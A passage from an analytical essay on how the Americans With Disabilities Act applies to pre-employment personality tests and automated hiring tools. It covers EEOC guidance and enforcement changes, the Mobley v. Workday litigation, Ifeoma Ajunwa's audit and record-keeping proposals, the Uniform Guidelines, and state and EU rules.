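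Timmons (2021), in *Pre-Employment Personality Tests, Algorithmic Bias, and the Americans With Disabilities Act*, criticizes another common defense, vendors' claim that a test is job-related because it compares applicants with an employer's top performers. People with mental disabilities are underrepresented in the workforce, so few of them are likely to be in the comparison group. The algorithm may then favor the personalities of people who have already had a chance to succeed.

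### Does a screen-out claim need statistics?

The ADA's phrase "an individual" suggests that a plaintiff doesn't need to compare pass rates between groups, which is how a disparate impact claim usually starts in a race or sex case under Title VII. In its 2022 document, the EEOC says that each disability is unique, and that a test may screen out one person however well other disabled people do on it. The federal guidelines that employers use to check tests for racial or sex bias do not apply to disability, so passing such a check does little to show that a test complies with the ADA.

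Timmons argues that applicants should be able to bring individual claims where no group statistics exist. Vendors say they cannot collect such statistics because the ADA prohibits asking applicants whether they have a disability. Timmons replies that this rule applies to hiring, and that vendors can recruit people with known conditions for research outside it. HireVue's study of autistic job seekers shows that a vendor can obtain such data.

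An individual claim still requires evidence that the disability led to the rejection. Someone in Kyle Behm's position would need the test score and the cut-off, and probably an expert to explain how bipolar disorder had affected the answers. Behm's experience in similar jobs would help show that he could do the work. Group statistics would make other explanations for the low score less likely. Without them, the employer can say that the applicant simply has an unsuitable personality.

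### Accessible tests and accommodations

The ADA also requires employers to accommodate an applicant's known physical or mental limitations, unless this would cause undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense. A separate clause on testing, (b)(7), requires results to reflect the skill the test is supposed to measure, not an applicant's impaired "sensory, manual, or speaking skills." An employer may still test those skills if they are what it wants to measure.

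Suppose an employer requires applicants to score 90% on an on-screen memory game. A blind applicant with an excellent memory would fail, although the job may not require sight. The employer would have to offer an accessible version or consider another test of memory, unless doing so would cause undue hardship.

The clause on testing does not mention mental or emotional impairments, so it offers little help to an applicant whose depression affects their answers. That applicant can instead use the general right to accommodation, and Timmons suggests asking for an alternative to the personality test or permission to skip it.

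An applicant can request an accommodation without mentioning the ADA. According to the EEOC's 2022 document, the applicant only has to tell the employer that a medical condition may make a test difficult or lower the result. If the applicant tells a vendor that runs the test for the employer, and the vendor does nothing, the employer is probably still responsible. Applicants can also ask for a reassessment after a poor score.

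An applicant with a hidden condition has to reveal it to request an accommodation, and the employer may ask for medical documents. The ADA bars employers from asking about disabilities before a job offer partly to protect applicants' privacy, but applicants may have to give up that privacy to avoid a personality test. They also need to know what the test measures. The Department of Justice's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring* advises employers to tell applicants what technology they use and how it will evaluate them, so that applicants can decide whether to request an accommodation.

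### Federal enforcement since 2022

The EEOC issued its guidance on hiring software in May 2022. It has since deleted guidance on AI in hiring under Title VII and the ADA, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The Justice Department, which enforces the ADA against state and local government employers, still had its own guidance online in July 2026, and that guidance referred readers to the EEOC document for more detail. Neither document created new duties, so removing one does not change what the ADA requires, but it leaves employers and applicants with less official advice about games and personality tests.

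A larger change came in April 2025, when President Donald Trump signed an executive order against federal agencies' use of disparate impact, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. In September, the EEOC gave instructions to close disparate impact investigations.

An executive order cannot repeal the screen-out clause, which Congress wrote into the ADA, but it can affect whether the government enforces the clause. In *Raytheon v. Hernandez* (2003), the Supreme Court cited the clause when it said that people can bring disparate impact claims under the ADA, so the EEOC has some basis for treating screen-out charges as disparate impact cases and closing them. A charge about one person's disability and score is harder to classify that way because it does not depend on a comparison between groups. The limits on medical questions and the duty to accommodate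 do not depend on disparate impact.

Applicants can still sue, but they first have to file a charge with the EEOC, usually within 180 days, or 300 days if a state or local law also covers the employer. Steven Karraker lost a separate claim over a promotion because he missed the 300-day limit. The deadline is especially difficult for people who learn only later that a test led to their rejection. Applicants also lose the help of an agency that can demand documents, as the EEOC did in its long investigation of Kroger's test.

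### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley filed the most closely watched private case, *Mobley v. Workday*, in 2023. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's hiring software. Mobley alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed his main claims to proceed, including a disparate impact claim under the ADA.

The disability claim of another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, has been more complicated. In March 2026 Lin dismissed an individual plaintiff's disability claim and gave the plaintiffs until March 27 to correct the complaint, HR Dive reported. Bussing wrote in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the order had changed little. Hughes then alleged that hiring algorithms can use medical leave, or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, as proxies for poor health.

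On June 22, 2026, Lin refused to dismiss this amended claim, which concerns "proxy indicators" of disability, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday had argued that Hughes was not allowed to add these allegations, but Lin found that the permission she had given earlier to amend the complaint covered them, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Lin did not decide whether Workday's software uses such proxies. Workday denies the claims and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

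The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants, including one for disability. Workday opposed this on November 10, 2026, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reported from the court filings. The company says the classes could include millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers, and that each employer decides which features to use and whom to reject. The three features listed in its brief compare applications with job postings or find past applicants for recruiters. None is a personality test, so a ruling on them would not directly decide whether a test like Kroger's is lawful.

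Workday also says the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of these features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence without the rates for each group, since most job applications end in rejection or silence. Workday's objection that the decisions were separate may be a bigger problem for a disability class. The ADA's focus on the individual lets one applicant sue without group statistics, but it makes it harder to show that thousands of people with different disabilities suffered the same harm. Lin is due to hear the arguments on March 9, 2027.

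## What rules does Ajunwa propose, and would they protect disabled applicants?

Ajunwa has put her proposals on automated hiring to Congress, the EEOC and other lawyers. She wants to make it easier for applicants to sue, and to require employers to have their hiring systems audited and keep a record of everyone who tries to apply. She would also require proof that each hiring criterion matters for the job, and would ban automated video interviews. All of these rules except the ban could apply to an online personality test.

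Ajunwa developed her proposed rules mostly with groups other than disabled applicants in mind. In her 2023 testimony, she relied on Title VII and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, not the ADA. When she testified to a House subcommittee in February 2020, she brought up the ADA only in connection with genetic testing in workplace wellness programs (House Committee on Education and Labor, *The Future of Work*, 2021).

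### Shifting the burden of proof

Ajunwa proposes a new type of claim under Title VII, which she calls "discrimination per se." Applicants can currently claim intentional discrimination, which is hard to prove, or disparate impact, which usually requires statistics that only the employer has. *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems* (Ajunwa, 2021) describes two applicants who lost for lack of evidence. Warren Gladden, a Black man, sued NASA over its résumé software, but NASA testified that the software did not consider race, gender or age, and the court dismissed the case. Alireza Vazirabadi stated on a Denver hospital's online form that he was over 40 and fluent in Farsi. The hospital hired two younger people, and the court found that his claim rested on conjecture.

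Under Ajunwa's proposal, an applicant would only have to point to a feature of the hiring system that seems egregiously discriminatory toward a protected group. The employer would then have to use audit results to show that the feature does not harm the group disproportionately.

If the ADA had such a rule, Kyle Behm could have pointed to the statement "You are always cheerful" in Kroger's test. Kroger would then have had to show that the statement did not put people with bipolar disorder at a disadvantage. The rule would matter less under the ADA than under Title VII, because the ADA already lets one applicant sue without group statistics. But applicants would no longer have to prove that a disability, and not ordinary temperament, lowered their score.

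Congress would probably have to create the new claim. Jenny Yang, a former EEOC chair, told the House subcommittee that the agency can issue guidance under Title VII, but guidance cannot add a cause of action to a statute. The ADA directs the EEOC to write employment regulations, but these must also be consistent with the statute.

Ajunwa also leaves open what counts as egregious. RadioShack's question about mood changes might qualify, but a question about optimism is a harder case. Few employers have audit results on disability that they could use to answer the claim. If courts held the missing data against employers, they could lose over almost any personality test that was challenged. If courts instead accepted an audit of race and sex, the claim would not help disabled applicants. A better version for the ADA would let the employer answer by proving that the job requires the trait and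 that no reasonable accommodation would solve the problem.

The case for a new claim is also somewhat weaker for questionnaires than for résumé software. Ajunwa cites the law professor Michael Selmi, who found that disparate impact had "proved an ill fit for any challenge other than to written examinations." A personality questionnaire is much closer to a written examination than a résumé-ranking program is.

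### Outside audits and a certification mark

In the 2021 article, Ajunwa proposes that employers regularly audit their own hiring results, as banks audit their finances, and submit to outside audits. The outside auditor could be a government agency or a private body modeled on LEED, which certifies green buildings. Teams of lawyers and software engineers or data scientists would check the algorithms periodically. Employers that passed could display a "Fair Automated Hiring Mark" in job advertisements. Some vendors refuse to reveal their formulas, so the auditor would promise to keep trade secrets confidential.

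By 2023 Ajunwa was asking the EEOC to require outside audits and either conduct them itself or certify the companies that do. She also wanted the agency to build its own auditing software, perhaps with the FTC. The EEOC could then offer audits to employers or use the software in investigations.

Her earlier article warns that political changes can make an agency ineffective, which is a good reason not to depend on the EEOC. It gives the example of 2017, when the acting chair suspended a rule requiring employers to report pay by race and sex. The EEOC's decision in 2025 to close its disparate impact investigations supports that warning, and makes it unlikely that the agency would build software to find such cases.

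A private certifier has a different weakness, since it earns money from the companies it certifies. Ajunwa acknowledges this and expects job applicants to expose a certifier that approves unfair systems. Her expectation seems optimistic, because most rejected applicants never learn what a test measured or how they scored.

She also describes an early outside audit of HireVue, which the company published in January 2021. The auditor, O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, reviewed only ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, not the custom algorithms that HireVue builds for particular employers. It said that this use was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. Ajunwa welcomed the audit as a voluntary step but thought it showed the need for common standards.

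### The problem of auditing for disability

An auditor checks a test for racial or sex bias by comparing how often each group passes. Under the EEOC's four-fifths rule, a pass rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. If 60% of one group and 45% of another pass, the ratio is 75%, so the test fails the check. The auditor has to know which group each applicant belongs to.

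At the House hearing, Representative Mark Takano asked how employers could find bias if applicants would not disclose sensitive information such as disability status. Ajunwa replied that "you can't compel applicants to release information that's protected information," but that employers could later compare the people who applied with those they hired. This doesn't solve the problem, because the comparison needs the same information that applicants would not disclose.

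In her 2021 article, Ajunwa gives a fuller answer for other groups. Paper applications used to have a tear-off sheet for demographic information, which the employer removed before anyone judged the application. She proposes an electronic version that applicants would have to complete and that decision-makers could not see until they had made their choice. It would collect information such as age, race and gender.

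Adding disability to a mandatory sheet would conflict with the ADA's ban on asking about it before a job offer, even if the hiring manager never saw the answer. Employers may ask more after making an offer, but those answers would not cover the people whom the test had already rejected. The EEOC allows voluntary questions about disability for affirmative action, but people with a hidden mental illness have good reasons not to answer them.

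Even complete answers could mislead an auditor, because disabilities differ so much. Suppose 1,000 people take a personality test and 100 of them have a disability. Of these 100, 80 have conditions that don't affect their test answers and 20 have depression. The table uses invented figures to show what happens when an auditor combines the two groups.

| Group | Applicants | Number passing | Pass rate | Ratio to non-disabled applicants |
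|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disability | 900 | 630 | 70% | 1.00 |
| Disability that doesn't affect the answers | 80 | 56 | 70% | 1.00 |
| Depression | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.71 |
| All disabled applicants | 100 | 66 | 66% | 0.94 |

The test passes the four-fifths check for disabled applicants as a whole but fails it for those with depression. However, 20 applicants with depression are too few for a reliable result. The gap of 20 percentage points is only about 1.9 standard deviations, and courts usually look for more than two or three. If the employer were filling ten different jobs, there might be only two applicants with depression for each.

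Auditors could avoid both problems by testing volunteers instead of applicants, as Timmons says vendors can. An outside auditor, or the EEOC with the software Ajunwa wants it to build, could recruit several hundred people with depression and a comparison group, and have everyone take the actual test. An auditor could also compare the test's questions with those in clinical questionnaires, which requires no data on applicants. Ajunwa's audits could protect disabled applicants if the rules required checks like these, but a requirement to compare pass rates would do little for them.

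### Audits in practice

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, comes closest to the audits Ajunwa proposed. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor check the tools every year and must publish a summary of the results. The required comparisons cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not disability.

An earlier version of New York City's law, a bill filed in February 2020, required an audit of a tool's predicted compliance with the city's employment discrimination law, which covers disability along with age, race, gender and other characteristics. Ajunwa described the bill as similar to her own proposal, but noted that it would apply only in the city and would have no connection to federal discrimination law. The law the city adopted requires a narrower audit, and the difference matters a great deal for personality tests.

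One provision of the law could help disabled applicants more directly. It requires employers to tell candidates in advance that they will use such a tool and which characteristics it will assess, and to explain how to request an accommodation or another selection process. The city's rules do not require employers to offer another process, although other laws may require an accommodation.

Research on pymetrics games suggests that even audits for race can miss disparities if they pool data from different jobs. Bommasani and colleagues found racial disparities in individual jobs that did not show up in the pooled figures. They had no results on disability, but the same thing could happen there.

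The study also counts against a suggestion Ajunwa made in 2021. She wrote that employers might replace standardized tests, whose results reflect unequal schooling, with video games that measure qualities such as social intelligence and conscientiousness. She cited an article by David Savage and Richard Bales, who argued that such games could reduce discrimination because they test individual skills. The racial disparities in the pymetrics data show that games are not guaranteed to do so. Switching to games could be worse for disabled applicants, since many participants in the CDT study could not finish them.

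### Lander's reply and the Uniform Guidelines

Esther Lander, an employment lawyer and former Justice Department official, told the House subcommittee that existing law could deal with the new tools. She relied on the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Lander said she had reviewed such tools for clients and had no difficulty applying the Guidelines to them.

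The Guidelines recognize three ways to show that a test is valid. Criterion validity means that scores predict job performance. Content validity means that the test reproduces part of the work, as a typing test does. Construct validity means that the test measures a trait the job requires. According to Lander, a proper study also has to explain what the test measures, so a vendor cannot rely on a "black box." She said that an algorithm that rejected people because of their zip code would fail even if zip codes correlated strongly with success, because the employer could not show competent test design.

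This is a serious answer to Ajunwa on race and sex. The two partly agree, since Ajunwa's fourth proposal to the EEOC was an advisory notice that the Guidelines govern automated hiring. They disagree mainly about whether applicants can get the evidence they need to enforce the rules.

The Guidelines are a poor answer to disability discrimination because they do not cover it. Section 1607.2(D) of the federal regulations excludes age discrimination and the duties under the Rehabilitation Act not to discriminate on the basis of "handicap." The ADA was passed 12 years after the Guidelines, and nobody has revised them to include it. In her written testimony in *The Future of Work*, Lander (2020) analyzes hiring tests only under Title VII and discusses disability only in connection with wellness programs.

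Another reason personality tests may escape the Guidelines is that an employer generally has to prove a test valid only if it has an adverse impact on a group the Guidelines cover. Lander writes that tools that measure personality are "far less likely" to have such an impact than traditional tests of cognitive ability. If she is right, employers are least likely to need proof of validity for the tests whose effect on disabled applicants most worries Ajunwa.

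Ajunwa's proposal would close this gap, because it would require every variable in an automated hiring system to be valid for the job, even if no one has found a difference between groups. As worded, it requires criterion, content and construct validity together, whereas the Guidelines accept any one of them. Taken literally, this would be very demanding. Lander says that employers seldom attempt construct validity because the research is arduous and expensive. Many might give up personality tests rather than validate them this way, which would help applicants like Behm.

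A weaker reading would achieve much less. A test meets the definition Ajunwa quotes if it is "significantly correlated" with important parts of job performance. In a study of 1,000 employees, a correlation of about 0.06 is statistically significant, even though the test score would explain less than half a percent of the variation in performance. Yang told the subcommittee that she did not believe correlations were enough to show validity, and she wanted the EEOC to explain why.

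Yang also wanted the government to update the Guidelines. In *Written EEOC Testimony on AI in Employment Decisions*, Scherer (2023) likewise told the EEOC that the Guidelines were still in effect but did not adequately reflect later changes in law and social science. To protect disabled applicants, a new version would have to cover the ADA and address whether a low scorer could do the job with an accommodation, which a study of average performance cannot show.

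### Records of failed applications

Ajunwa wants hiring systems to keep records of rejected applications and of those that people began but could not finish. This is one of her more modest proposals, and the one that would need the fewest changes to help disabled applicants. A blind applicant whose screen reader cannot interpret a game is unable to finish the application, much like the man in Massachusetts whose graduation year was missing from the menu.

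If many attempts end on the same page, an employer can tell that the page has a problem without knowing who is disabled. Ajunwa lists "technical or accessibility problems" among the things such records might reveal. The records would also preserve the answers and scores that a rejected applicant needs for a lawsuit, but they would not expose a biased questionnaire that everyone can complete. To protect privacy, she proposes restricting access to the data at first, deleting it after a set period and penalizing companies that resell it.

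She also wants to prevent what she calls "algorithmic blackballing," in which a profile from one application leads to rejection from other jobs. This matters particularly for people with bipolar disorder, because a score from a depressive episode could count against them in applications made months later. Without quick federal action, Ajunwa looks to unions to negotiate limits on reusing these profiles, but she concedes that unions usually bargain for people who already have jobs.

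The proposals lack a strong right for applicants to know in advance what a test will measure. Disabled applicants need this information to decide whether to ask for an accommodation. Yang suggested a workers' bill of rights that would include an explanation of how algorithms make decisions and a way to challenge them.

### Rules in the states and Europe

When a member of Congress asked witnesses in 2020 for one thing Congress could do right away, Ajunwa asked for federal regulation of automated hiring as a whole. The regulation would cover what information employers collect, how they evaluate it and what happens to it afterward. Some states and the European Union have since adopted some of what she proposed, and several of their rules address disability more directly than hers do.

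California's regulations on automated decision systems, which took effect in October 2025, expressly cover tests that use questions, puzzles or games to measure personality traits or reaction time. Under the regulations, a system that measures reaction time may discriminate against people with certain disabilities, and the employer may need to provide an accommodation. Employers must keep the related records for four years. The regulations do not require audits, but courts can consider whether an employer tested its system for bias, which gives employers a reason to test.

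Since 2020, Illinois has required employers that use AI to analyze video interviews to notify applicants, explain how the AI works and get their consent. Ajunwa called the law "a step in the right direction" but criticized its undefined terms and lack of penalties. A broader Illinois law, in effect since January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups, including disabled people, and requires employers to give notice that they are using AI. A questionnaire with a fixed scoring key might fall outside both laws, even if it resembles one scored by AI.

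The EU has gone furthest toward the ban Ajunwa wants on video interviews that read emotions. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission interprets this to include recruitment. Such a ban would help an autistic applicant whose face or voice the software misreads. But the Commission limits the EU ban to systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it does not apply to a written question about feeling sad.

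The AI Act also addresses the shortage of data for audits. It classifies hiring software as high-risk and allows its providers to process sensitive information, including health data, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers still need people to disclose a mental illness, and applicants in Europe may be no more willing to do that than those in the United States.
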